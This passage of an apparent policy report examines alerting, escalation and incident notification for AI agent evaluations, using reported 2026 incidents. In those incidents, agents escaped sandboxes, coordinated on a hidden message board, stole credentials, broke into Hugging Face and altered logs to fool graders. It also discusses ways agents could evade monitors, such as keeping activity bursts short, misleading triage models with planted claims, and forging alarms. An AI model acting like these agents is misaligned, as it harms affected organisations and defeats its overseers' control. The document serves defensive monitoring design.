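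Deleting a rule is the simplest remedy and often the right one, since staff learn nothing from an alert that never needs action. But some alerts that seem unimportant are early signs of serious problems. On the monitors that Drew and colleagues studied, a noisy heart signal produced only a silent "Artifact" message. If the noise continued, the monitor could stop detecting abnormal rhythms altogether, including fatal ones. Deleting the message would have removed the warning that the monitor might soon miss these rhythms. Before deleting a rule, a developer should check whether its alerts tend to come before more serious problems.

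Grouping alerts works well for conditions that persist. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors announce atrial fibrillation only when it starts and when it ends. An AI developer can send one alert when an agent starts scanning and add later attempts to that alert. The phone must ring again if something new happens, such as a successful login, a different target or a higher severity.

Hospital data also support a short delay before an alarm sounds. Nearly all of the true ventricular tachycardia alarms were for brief episodes, so waiting to see whether an episode continued would have removed most of these alarms. Unlike a patient's heart, however, an AI agent might learn how long the delay is and keep each burst of activity shorter. The developer can guard against this by also counting activity over a longer period, so that ten short bursts in an hour raise an alert even if none would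 alone. Alerts for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a model's weights to an outside server, should have no delay.

Routing an alert to the team running the evaluation helps because that team knows the context and can immediately recognize its own authorized scan. But the team also has a reason to see its run as harmless, and OpenAI's on-call staff wrongly judged a run harmless on 27 June. The developer could let the evaluation team explain an alert but require someone on another team to close it.

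There is little evidence that rotation reduces alarm fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* describes a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital. Alarm fatigue did not differ significantly between nurses who reported working more than eight days a month and those who reported working fewer. The sample was small and the survey recorded how nurses felt instead of how fast they responded, so it doesn't rule out a benefit. Rotation has other advantages, such as keeping engineers rested and more alert at night, but each handover should include a written list of unexplained alerts.

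### Rules for suppressing alerts

Several of these remedies suppress alerts, meaning that software records them without notifying anyone. The monitoring guidelines that Sidhu and colleagues published in 2026 allow suppression only if the logic is transparent and auditable and never hides new types of anomaly or alerts in high-severity categories. Under the guidelines, organizations should also set limits for false positives and false negatives, and review alert thresholds regularly and after major changes such as a model update. The guidelines cover AI systems already in use, but a developer could also apply them to evaluations and training runs.

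Auditable suppression means logging every suppressed alert with the rule that suppressed it and that rule's author, reason, and expiry date. The expiry date is important because the reason for a rule can stop applying. If an engineer silences scan alerts from one machine during a two-week security test, the silence should end with the test.

The ban on hiding serious alerts has a weakness, because software assigns the severity before anyone reads the alert. If a detector rates the scan in run 212 as "low", a suppression rule can hide it without breaking the ban. It is also difficult to define what counts as "new", because an agent's escape may consist entirely of familiar actions, such as a scan, a login and a download, in an order nobody has seen before. A developer can reduce both problems by basing the ban on facts that need little judgement. For example, the ban could cover every alert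 about a sandbox connecting to a machine outside its permitted list, whatever severity the detector assigned.

### Triage by AI

An AI model can read thousands of alerts a day without getting bored, and OpenAI's layered monitors already take advantage of this. The model that Roelofs and colleagues tested made very few mistakes, but it ranked patterns of alerts on an office network, so the result may not apply to a language model that evaluates the behaviour of another AI agent.

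Human analysts are the natural standard of comparison for a triage model, but they make mistakes too. In the European study, 17% of analysts' answers were wrong, although the researchers had deliberately included hard cases. A model trained on analysts' past decisions will learn some of their mistakes. Training it on their written explanations too could make the problem worse, because most of the explanations in the study were wrong or imprecise.

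How much a mistake matters depends on what the model is allowed to do. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, who has founded a company around the idea, to have AI agents respond first to operational problems. The agents would investigate alerts, fix what they could and page a person only when they were stuck. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but he worries about the rare incident in which an agent's attempted repairs make things worse before anyone is called. People would then have to understand both the original fault and the agent's changes, perhaps while the agent was still making more. This is a forecast, but the July incident gives it some support because OpenAI's agents pursued their goals in ways their developers hadn't expected.

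A model that only sorts alerts can't do that kind of damage, but it can still become a single point of failure. Suppose two detectors together miss 9% of incidents. If every alert then goes through a triage model that wrongly closes 5% of real incidents, the share of incidents missed rises to about 14%. If an attacker learns how to fool the triage model every time, that share rises to 100%, and adding more detectors won't help.

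The agent under investigation may be able to mislead a triage model, which has to read a transcript that the agent largely wrote. A sentence such as "the security team approved this scan" could lead the model to close the alert. The model should therefore check for permission in the register of authorized tests, which the agent must not be able to edit, and treat anything the agent wrote as a claim to verify.

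It is safer to have the model prepare the check and a person close serious alerts. For run 212, the model could collect the run's permissions, the list of machines that answered and the relevant part of the transcript, so that the engineer can decide in a minute instead of twenty. The engineer would then have the kind of quick check that kept the students in the second experiment from ignoring alarms. The top-level alarm should bypass the model, and any other alert should go straight to the engineer if the model doesn't answer within a set time.

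The developer will probably still let the model close minor alerts, and reading a random sample of these won't reveal rare mistakes quickly. If the model closes 1,000 alerts a day and one in 5,000 of them is a real incident, it makes a serious mistake every five days on average. Staff who read 2% of the closed alerts will find one of these mistakes about every 250 days. They can find mistakes sooner by staging incidents. If they secretly add one a day and the model closes 5% of them, they can expect the first wrong closure within about three weeks.

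## From alert to action: escalation and default responses

When an engineer concludes that an alert is real, the agent is still running. Someone has to decide to stop it, and that person needs the authority to do so and a working control. Staff at OpenAI noticed part of what their agents were doing on three occasions before the intrusion into Hugging Face, but each time the agents' work continued or soon resumed.

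### OpenAI's warnings from May to July

OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds some details about who knew what. The last column of the table is an interpretation, since OpenAI doesn't assign each failure to a stage.

| Date | What people saw | Who knew | What they decided | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | One internal team | OpenAI reports no decision | Escalation |
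| 27 June | A port sweep inside the research network | On-call staff | The run need not stop | Judgement of severity |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken over the server that supplied their software packages | Incident responders and their leaders | Rebuild the server and resume evaluations on 7 July | Scope of the response |
| 11 to 13 July | Nothing | Nobody at OpenAI | None | Detection |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity connected with the same server | Incident responders | Stop the evaluations | Speed |

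The May observation came from people, not a detector. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team told anyone else, only that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident almost six weeks later were unaware of the message board and its significance.

When the on-call staff traced the port sweep of 27 June to a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI says they also linked it to agents that were using the package server to leave messages and reach other machines. If so, the on-call staff already had the information that their leaders still lacked eight days later. Knowing which agents had caused the sweep explained the alert but didn't establish whether those agents had permission. OpenAI wrote this account after a long investigation, so it may make the responders' understanding in June seem clearer than it was.

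The agents used the package server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorized user account and other signs that someone had administrator control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a replacement running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than six hours after opening a security incident.

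This repair was fast, but it treated the problem as a software flaw. The responders closed the route the agents had used, and evaluations resumed before anyone had worked out why agents kept looking for routes. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet another way. The rebuild had wiped the message board, but by that afternoon the agents had a new one.

OpenAI's timeline lists no alert from then until 19 July. By that date the Hugging Face intrusion was over, and agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

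| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert about unusual account activity |
| 14:43 | Agents steal credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of a machine that hosts the package server |
| 17:34 | An agent solves the exercise it was originally given |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs |

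The agents therefore did much of that day's damage after the alert. One reason the responders were slow is that the alert concerned accounts on the package server and didn't identify a run. They had to work out which evaluation was responsible before they could stop it, and they didn't connect the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July. An alert that identifies the run, like the invented one for run 212, removes the delay of finding the responsible evaluation.

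### The alerts at Target

In late 2013, thieves stole payment card details and personal information belonging to as many as 110 million customers of the US retail chain Target. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, reconstructs the theft from press reports and expert analyses.

Target's antivirus software detected suspicious behaviour on a server around 28 November. On 30 November, the attackers installed software to move stolen data out of the network, and a separate detection system sent Target's security team an urgent alert. The attackers updated their software twice around midnight on 2 December, which set off more alerts. The data began leaving on 2 December, so Target had about two days after the first urgent alert to prevent the theft entirely. Target's officials testified that they learned of the breach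 from the Department of Justice on 12 December.

The committee's staff offer very little support for the common view that Target was a case of alarm fatigue. They write only that the security team might have taken the alert for a false positive if the system raised alarms frequently. They don't report how many alerts the team received, how many were false, or whether the team had become slower to respond.

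Other explanations fit the same facts. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", which gave a busy analyst little reason to open it first. The team may have looked at it and misjudged it, as OpenAI's staff did in June. Or several people may have seen it and each assumed someone else was dealing with it. The evidence in the staff report isn't enough to show which explanation is right, and according to the report, the full story might have to wait for Target's own investigation.

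According to the report, Target's detection system could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target hadn't allowed it to. The report doesn't include the company's reason. A retailer might worry that a mistaken deletion would break its checkouts, especially on the Saturday after Thanksgiving, when the first urgent alert arrived. A less drastic setting would have moved the suspicious file somewhere it couldn't run and let staff restore it later. With neither setting on, the attackers' software kept running for as long as nobody made a decision.

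### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

A developer can settle four things before an alert arrives.

| Arrangement | Meaning | Example for run 212 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | One named person is responsible for the alert until she closes it or someone else accepts it | The on-call engineer owns it from the moment she takes charge |
| Authority to stop | That person may stop the activity without asking anyone, and has a control that does it | She may pause any evaluation and won't have to justify a needless pause |
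| Escalation trigger | A written condition that obliges her to pass the alert to someone with more authority or expertise | The agent contacted a machine outside its permitted list |
| Default action | What happens to the activity if nobody decides in time | The run pauses at 02:30 |

These escalation arrangements failed in different ways. The 27 June alert had owners, but apparently no trigger for them to escalate it. Target's alerts had no default action. On 20 September, OpenAI's staff weren't sure whether they had to stop the run.

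Responders also need the authority to stop many runs at once. METR (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board in July, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. An engineer who could stop only one run would have left nearly all of these agents running. OpenAI is building tools that stop evaluations by type of workload, type of agent or task, so that responders don't have to find each run separately.

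OpenAI's escalation triggers are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents or runs, and getting around another organization's security controls. The first two would have applied to what the team saw in May and to what the on-call staff found in June. This is weak evidence that the triggers work, because OpenAI chose them after studying those events.

The plan ties triggers to severity levels, which can be wrong. After the September incident, OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by the same route. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor hadn't given all of them the severity the company expected. In some cases, the monitor treated the agent's failure to get the information it wanted as a sign that it hadn't got out, although its requests had left the closed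 environment. It is safer to base a trigger on what the agent tried to do than on whether it gained anything.

OpenAI also plans to specify who may approve a restart. On 7 July, the decision about restarting mattered as much as the decision to stop. A useful condition for restarting would be that someone can explain both how and why the agents acted as they did.

### OpenAI's half-hour rules

In August, OpenAI announced rules for alerts from the AI monitors that review its agents' reasoning and actions:

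1. When a monitor finds concerning activity, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. This is a goal rather than a guarantee.
2. The gravest alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour.
3. The people paged may end the experiment.
4. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
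5. If nobody answers within a short time, the system ends the evaluation. In August, OpenAI was still developing this last step.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the fourth rule as an immediate halt, but in OpenAI's own wording it is an expectation that staff will act. The difference matters, because an expectation fails if staff are confused or asleep. The round-the-clock paging also had gaps, since in late October most notices to responders still went out only in office hours.

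If staff use both half hours in full, an agent can continue for an hour after a monitor finds a problem. On 19 July, that would have meant a pause at 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. This comparison favors the procedure, because the 19 July alert came from a different tool and didn't identify a run. An hour is also too long to prevent some individual thefts. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials to their message board 26 minutes after obtaining the first confidential data from its servers.

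The fourth rule, as worded, could allow the mistake of 27 June to happen again. The port sweep was real, so the alert was not a false positive and the rule seems to require a pause. But staff who have traced a sweep to a cybersecurity evaluation might think they have explained the alert and can close it. The rule would be clearer if it required them to name the person who authorized the activity.

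The 20 September incident was an early test of the rules. Staff acknowledged the alert at 10:05. The alert was correct, as the agent had reached the internet, so under the August rule they should have paused the run by about 10:35, but they did not stop it until 12:34.

The automatic stop, which failed, seems to have made the human decision harder. Staff who expect software to stop any run that needs stopping can easily assume that it has cleared a run that continues. A failed automatic stop should therefore raise its own alarm, with an instruction to stop the run by hand. OpenAI's stop was late but thorough. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the company later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and decided never to resume training the model involved.

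### Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a system called Control Room, which lets a person or a monitor stop any research job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* explains how it works:

1. A new job requests an identifier from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
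3. The inference engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If someone has stopped the job, the engine refuses the request.

A stop may not take effect for up to 35 seconds because the engines briefly store recent permissions instead of checking permission for every request. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate this delay.

The design addresses one of the problems from September. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that OpenAI put the control in the inference engines because researchers' own code varies from job to job and changes often. A job therefore can't keep using the model by ignoring an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request, so its failure is as noticeable as the failure of a monitor that must issue permits for a run to continue. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд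 останавливает ИИ-модель*, this rule already applied to research on the most advanced models in November, and OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest.

Control Room has the functions needed to end an evaluation when nobody answers a page, but it is unclear whether OpenAI uses them that way. The press accounts describe a person or a monitor stopping a job, but none describes a timer doing so because a page went unanswered.

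CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives an instruction. In September, the delay was in giving that instruction. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped, or how many stops followed false alerts.

Stopping the model doesn't stop everything the agent has started. The surrounding research process can continue without the model, and so can a program the agent has installed on another company's machine. In July, agents left programs on Hugging Face's servers that regularly fetched new instructions. Cutting off the model would have stopped the new instructions, but the programs would have kept running until someone removed them. For run 212, the engineer needs to disconnect the network as well as pause the agent.

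### When a default pause is worthwhile

A default pause stops many harmless runs in order to catch a few harmful ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on three quantities:

- the probability p that the alert is a real incident
- the cost C of a needless pause
- the harm H that a pause would prevent if the incident is real

The reasoning is the same as for raising an alert, so pausing is worthwhile when

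p > C / (C + H)

C is higher than the cost of a false alert, because a pause leaves expensive computers idle as well as taking up staff time.

| Size of H | Pause if p is above |
|---|---|
| Equal to C | 50% |
| 10 times C | 9% |
| 100 times C | 1% |
| 1,000 times C | 0.1% |

Suppose a needless pause costs $20,000 and an uninterrupted incident costs $2 million, so that H is 100 times C. If 2% of alerts are real, the developer gets 49 false alerts for every real one. Pausing for every alert then wastes $980,000 for each $2 million of harm it prevents. If only 0.5% are real, preventing the same harm takes 199 needless pauses, which cost almost $4 million, so the developer should improve the detector before making pausing the default.

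H includes only the harm that the pause prevents. If an agent has already installed programs elsewhere and pausing it would prevent only half the damage, the threshold in this example doubles to about 2%.

A 1% threshold also means that staff have to be 99% sure the activity is harmless before they let a run continue. An engineer who is 90% sure should still pause the run, because a 10% chance of a real incident is ten times the threshold. This supports OpenAI's decision to require proof that the alert is false rather than proof that it is real.

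A second opinion can supply some of that proof. Suppose 10% of the gravest alerts are real, and a reviewer classifies both real and false alerts correctly 83% of the time, the overall score of the analysts that Moosmann and colleagues tested. If the reviewer calls an alert harmless, the chance that it is real falls to

0.10 × 0.17 / (0.10 × 0.17 + 0.90 × 0.83) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2%, which is still too high to continue. If a second reviewer independently agrees, the chance falls to about 0.5%. For these alerts, then, one person should be able to pause a run, but two should have to agree before it continues. The second reviewer helps much less if she only reads the first one's explanation.

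### Pausing first or asking first

OpenAI's rules give staff half an hour to investigate an alert before they have to pause. Whether they should pause first depends on how much of the loss from a pause comes from the interruption itself rather than from idle time. If idle time is the only loss, staff gain nothing by waiting, because each minute of investigation involves the same choice between idle computers and possible harm. An alert that justifies a pause after 30 minutes therefore justified one at the start.

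But a pause may have a fixed cost, such as work lost when the run restarts. Suppose this cost is $20,000, 2% of alerts are real, and the engineer can identify every false alert within 30 minutes. Pausing at once wastes $19,600 per alert on average. If a real incident does $10,000 of harm a minute, waiting half an hour costs

0.02 × 30 × $10,000 = $6,000

so she should investigate first. Above about $33,000 a minute, she should pause first. Not all harm grows steadily, however. An agent that can copy a model's weights to an outside server may do nearly all its damage in the first few minutes.

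The developer can also reduce the fixed loss from each pause by saving the training run's progress more often. If the run saves every ten minutes, a pause loses at most ten minutes of work, so pausing first makes sense for many more alerts.

OpenAI already uses a pause-first system in another setting, to monitor a model that works on long tasks (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The monitor can pause a session when the model seems to be getting around a restriction, then alert the user, who can let it continue if the alert was false. Pausing first stops any harmful activity from continuing while the user is away. The weakness is that the user who judges the alert also wants the task finished.

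### False warnings of nuclear attack

A default action makes sense only if people can undo it. False alarms in missile-warning systems during the Cold War show why.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. Within minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

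On two occasions three days apart in June 1980, a faulty computer chip made US warning displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. The sensors themselves showed no attack.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The cause was sunlight reflected off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alert as a false alarm, though he had no proof. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

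Suppose that either country had adopted a rule like OpenAI's, but with a missile launch in place of the pause. The rule would have required a launch unless the staff could conclusively show that the warning was false. In 1979 and 1980, officers could probably have shown this in time by consulting other sensors. Petrov couldn't have, so the rule would have required a launch.

The formula gives the same answer. For a launch, C is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and H is the harm a launch would prevent if the attack were real. A launch can't stop missiles already in the air, so H is probably smaller than C. If C is ten times H, launching requires more than 91% confidence that the attack is real, and no warning from a single system in those years deserved that much confidence.

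Like a pause, the bomber crews' response was quick and bought time, and the crews could reverse it by switching their engines off. But the other side might have noticed the preparations and mistaken them for an attack, a risk that pausing an AI evaluation doesn't carry.

A developer's default response should therefore be steps that staff can reverse, such as pausing the agent, disconnecting the network and preserving the logs. Deleting a model or wiping a server should need a human decision. OpenAI's plan to end an evaluation when nobody answers is in between. Staff can restart the evaluation but may lose its progress, and possibly evidence of what the agent was doing.

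### Pressure to make the detector less sensitive

Researchers can ignore a false alert that only sends a message. If a false alert pauses their work, they have a reason to complain about the detector, and the quickest way to satisfy them is to make it less sensitive. Over a few months, a default pause could lead to a detector that raises almost no alerts. The company would notice that it had fewer interruptions, but not that it was missing more incidents.

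The pressure will be greatest where a pause is most expensive, as in a large training run. But a run that pauses for one hour a week loses only about 0.6% of its time. By comparison, eWeek reports that OpenAI's continuous monitoring takes roughly 20% more computing power than the monitored work alone. A company that accepts this overhead can probably accept an occasional idle hour.

The threshold should also be set by a team that doesn't own the runs, so that the decision isn't left to people under pressure. Any proposal to raise it should include an estimate of the incidents the detector would then miss. Publishing the number of pauses and the share that turned out to be needless would help outsiders check how the detector is being used. A sharp fall in pauses with no improvement in precision would suggest that someone had just made the detector less sensitive. OpenAI hasn't released these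 figures for Control Room, so outsiders can't yet tell whether this is happening there.

### Alarms sent to stop work

If an alarm stops work automatically, anyone who can forge one can stop work too, whether that is an outside attacker, a disgruntled employee, or an AI agent. If each alarm pauses a run for half an hour, 48 forged alarms a day would keep it stopped permanently. Similarly, an attacker who disables Control Room blocks every request to the models it covers.

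Digital signatures make alarms harder to forge, but an attacker can also provoke a genuine alarm, for example by making a harmless program contact a forbidden address. Limiting the number of automatic pauses per day would be a bad solution, because an agent could use up the limit with false alarms and then act without being automatically paused.

Repeated false alarms are better treated as an incident in their own right, with the run paused while someone traces their source. Someone forging alarms can then cause a costly delay, but a stopped evaluation can't break into anyone's systems, and the forgery attracts attention. The more serious danger is that staff get tired of the interruptions and turn off the automatic pause. Anyone planning a real attack would want that, so turning it off should require approval from someone outside the affected team.

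This reasoning applies to research runs. For an AI system that customers depend on, such as one that handles emergency calls, a forged alarm could cause serious harm by itself. C is then much larger, and the default should probably be to switch to a simpler backup system.

### Hindsight and the replayed alert

To judge fairly how staff handled the alert of 27 June, we would need to know how many similar sweeps they had seen before and how many had been harmless. Their decision is easy to criticize now that we know what happened in July. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

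A long record of harmless sweeps would only partly excuse the staff. Even after 200 in a row, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.5% of such sweeps are real incidents. If H is 100 times C, a rate close to that limit would still justify a pause. If the staff had already found the message board, they also had reason to consider this sweep unusual.

Stopping the run might not have prevented the intrusion. Agents had gained administrator rights on the package server the day before, and OpenAI trained the model that led the July attack during the period when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. Stopping one evaluation would not have revoked those rights or changed the behavior the model had learned in training. Escalating the alert might have done more, because someone with a wider view could have connected it with what the other team had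 seen in May.

In August, OpenAI estimated that its new monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Like the figure from the later replay, this estimate is the company's own and was made with hindsight.

The estimates also concern only the page, and OpenAI had real alerts much earlier than that, on 27 June (two weeks before the intrusion) and 5 July (six days before). An alert that agents had reached the public internet would have been harder to dismiss than one about a port sweep, so the new monitors might well have made a difference. But replaying recorded activity can't show what the person paged would have decided. OpenAI could find out more by replaying the incident as an unannounced exercise for evaluation staff who haven't studied it, and measuring how long they take to stop the run.

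## Alerts between developers, authorities and affected parties

Stopping run 212 ends the agent's activity, but it doesn't help a company whose server the agent has already entered. That company must change passwords and perhaps remove programs, and it may not start until someone tells it about the intrusion.

An alert is harder to deliver outside an organization than inside it. The two sides have no tools in common, so neither can open the other's logs, and both have secrets to protect. The sender may not know whom to call, and the recipient may not believe a stranger who phones about stolen passwords, since criminals make calls like that too.

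The sender also has reasons to wait. Warning a victim may mean admitting fault, so a developer risks more than the false alarm an engineer risks by waking a colleague. After the Hugging Face intrusion, 15 US states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and weeks later Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. When such legal action is possible, lawyers will want to check every sentence of a notice before it goes out.

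### Three late notifications

Three cases from 2026 show where delays in alerting occur. In the third, an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| | Hugging Face | Three organizations that Anthropic's models broke into | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11 to 13 July | From April | 18 June |
| Developer learned of it | 20 July | July | August |
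| Developer gave notice | 20 July | 27 July | 10 September |
| Start of event to notice | 9 days | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 84 days |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI then asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data. OpenAI's report dates this inquiry to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists it under 16 July.

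On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because the intruder had used them. Its investigators had also found the same account and the network name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI learned from these matches that its own agents were probably the intruder.

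The two companies might have found the connection on 17 July if they had compared their findings. OpenAI hadn't yet found the stolen credentials, but it could have recognized the name of its own server. It isn't clear whether Hugging Face had seen that name by then. If it had, it could have revealed the connection by answering OpenAI's question with a list of suspicious names and accounts, two days before agents broke into OpenAI's internal systems.

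OpenAI found that even earlier, on 13 May, an agent had searched Hugging Face with a user's access token that was already exposed on the internet. On 26 May, other agents used six more exposed tokens to create a repository and set up a web proxy. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July intrusion, and it doesn't say when it discovered that the tokens had been used. With prompt notice, Hugging Face would at least have known that AI agents were collecting its users' credentials.

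OpenAI was much faster to alert JFrog, which makes the package server software OpenAI uses. On 6 July, one day after its responders found the takeover, OpenAI reported the flaw the agents had exploited. Software companies have long had procedures for receiving such reports, and reporting a flaw in another company's product doesn't mean admitting fault. OpenAI also needed JFrog to fix the flaw. One case isn't enough to tell which of these factors mattered most, but none of them applied when OpenAI's agents were the problem.

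Anthropic's victims depended almost entirely on Anthropic to alert them, because two of the three had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic found the break-ins only when it searched old transcripts, so nearly all of the delay in alerting the victims came before Anthropic knew.

Of the 84 days in the Medicare case, 44 to 74 passed before OpenAI knew, depending on when in August it found out. The other 10 to 40 passed between discovery and notice. A deadline that starts at discovery could have saved more time here than in the other two cases.

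### Deadlines in the law

Several laws require AI developers to report incidents. Sidhu and colleagues set out the definitions and most of the deadlines.

| Rule | Applies from | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | August 2025 | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | 2025 | The AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
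| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | See below | National authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if lives are at risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | New York State | 72 hours |

The code of practice turns Article 55's vague wording into specific deadlines for developers that sign it. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights to an outside machine. New York gives developers 72 hours, according to the governor's December 2025 announcement of the law, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

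Article 73 currently has little to apply to. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and the EU has postponed the main duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

All of these deadlines are too long for an incident as fast as the July intrusion, which spread across Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours. Even the shortest, California's 24-hour limit, is almost twice that long, and New York's 72-hour limit and the 15-day limit are both more than five times as long.

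The deadlines also start when the developer becomes aware of an incident or determines that there was one. A developer that never searches its old transcripts may therefore never face a deadline, while one that searches them, as Anthropic did, takes on legal duties by doing so. Regulators could reduce this incentive not to search by requiring regular searches.

### Near misses and internal models

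A developer's duty to report depends on how an incident is defined. The EU defines a "serious incident" as one that causes actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so near misses don't count.

California's definition has four parts. Two cover deaths or injuries that result when someone steals or alters a model's weights, or when a developer loses control of a model. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count. New York adopted California's definition in place of an earlier one based on 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage.

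In July, only the fourth part could plausibly have applied to OpenAI. Its agents tried to alter logs to fool automated graders, and OpenAI had designed the evaluation to provoke hacking rather than deception. But lawyers could argue at length about whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A responder can't settle that question during an incident, so a developer needs a simpler rule for deciding whom to warn.

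Another gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. The Next Web points out that Article 55's duties apply once a model is on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the July intrusion was never released. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 models. One agent running on Sol executed code on a Hugging Face machine, and another copied rows from a private dataset to a public one. OpenAI might therefore have to report the incident to the EU, although these agents ran without the commercial version's safeguards, and it is unclear whether that makes a legal difference.

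California's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, doesn't mention whether a model is on sale, so an internal model probably counts.

### Reporting and warning

These laws require reports to officials, but they don't give anyone a way to warn a victim at night. Even if OpenAI had reported the Medicare files to California on the day it found out, the Australian government would have learned of them only if California had passed the report on.

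Governments can create a duty to report incidents without setting up a live alert channel, or set up a channel without creating a duty. The duty requires a definition of what must be reported, a deadline and a penalty, while the channel requires a telephone number, a person who answers it and a way for that person to check who is calling. California has a duty to report, while the United States and China have announced a channel without saying when anyone must use it.

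*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends a system for reporting adverse events because even well-designed safety policies can't prevent every harm. Authorities can use the reports to learn which harms occur in practice and where existing regulators lack the power to act.

A single law can require both warnings and reports. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers cybersecurity in important industries, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. The sender doesn't have to understand the incident before sending the early warning. An AI law could use the same stages but set a much shorter deadline for the early warning and require that it also go to the victim.

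### Groups that share warnings

Companies in many industries, including banking, health care and electricity, already exchange warnings about cyberattacks through industry-run information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI. That year, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

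Such groups work best when every member faces the same threat. If one developer discovers a new way for agents to escape, the others can check their own sandboxes. But an agreement among developers doesn't cover the operator of an Australian health portal, and a developer can't know in advance whose systems its agents will enter.

In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked possible priorities for AI security. They put information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, the company whose test machines were online by mistake in Anthropic's incidents, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from some of the paper's recommendations. Sharing incident reports isn't an obvious source of income for Irregular, though, so the conflict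 of interest seems less serious for this recommendation than for those on testing and auditing.

Outside evaluators who work inside a developer are another possible route. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research came to OpenAI only after the July incident. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could see an alert within minutes and ask the engineers what it means. Whether she could warn a victim depends on her contract. If she needs the developer's permission to speak to outsiders, she may improve the developer's decisions, but she isn't an independent channel for alerts.

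### The US–China incident channel

The most prominent new channel is between governments. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The talks did not cover US chip export controls, which would have been far more contentious.

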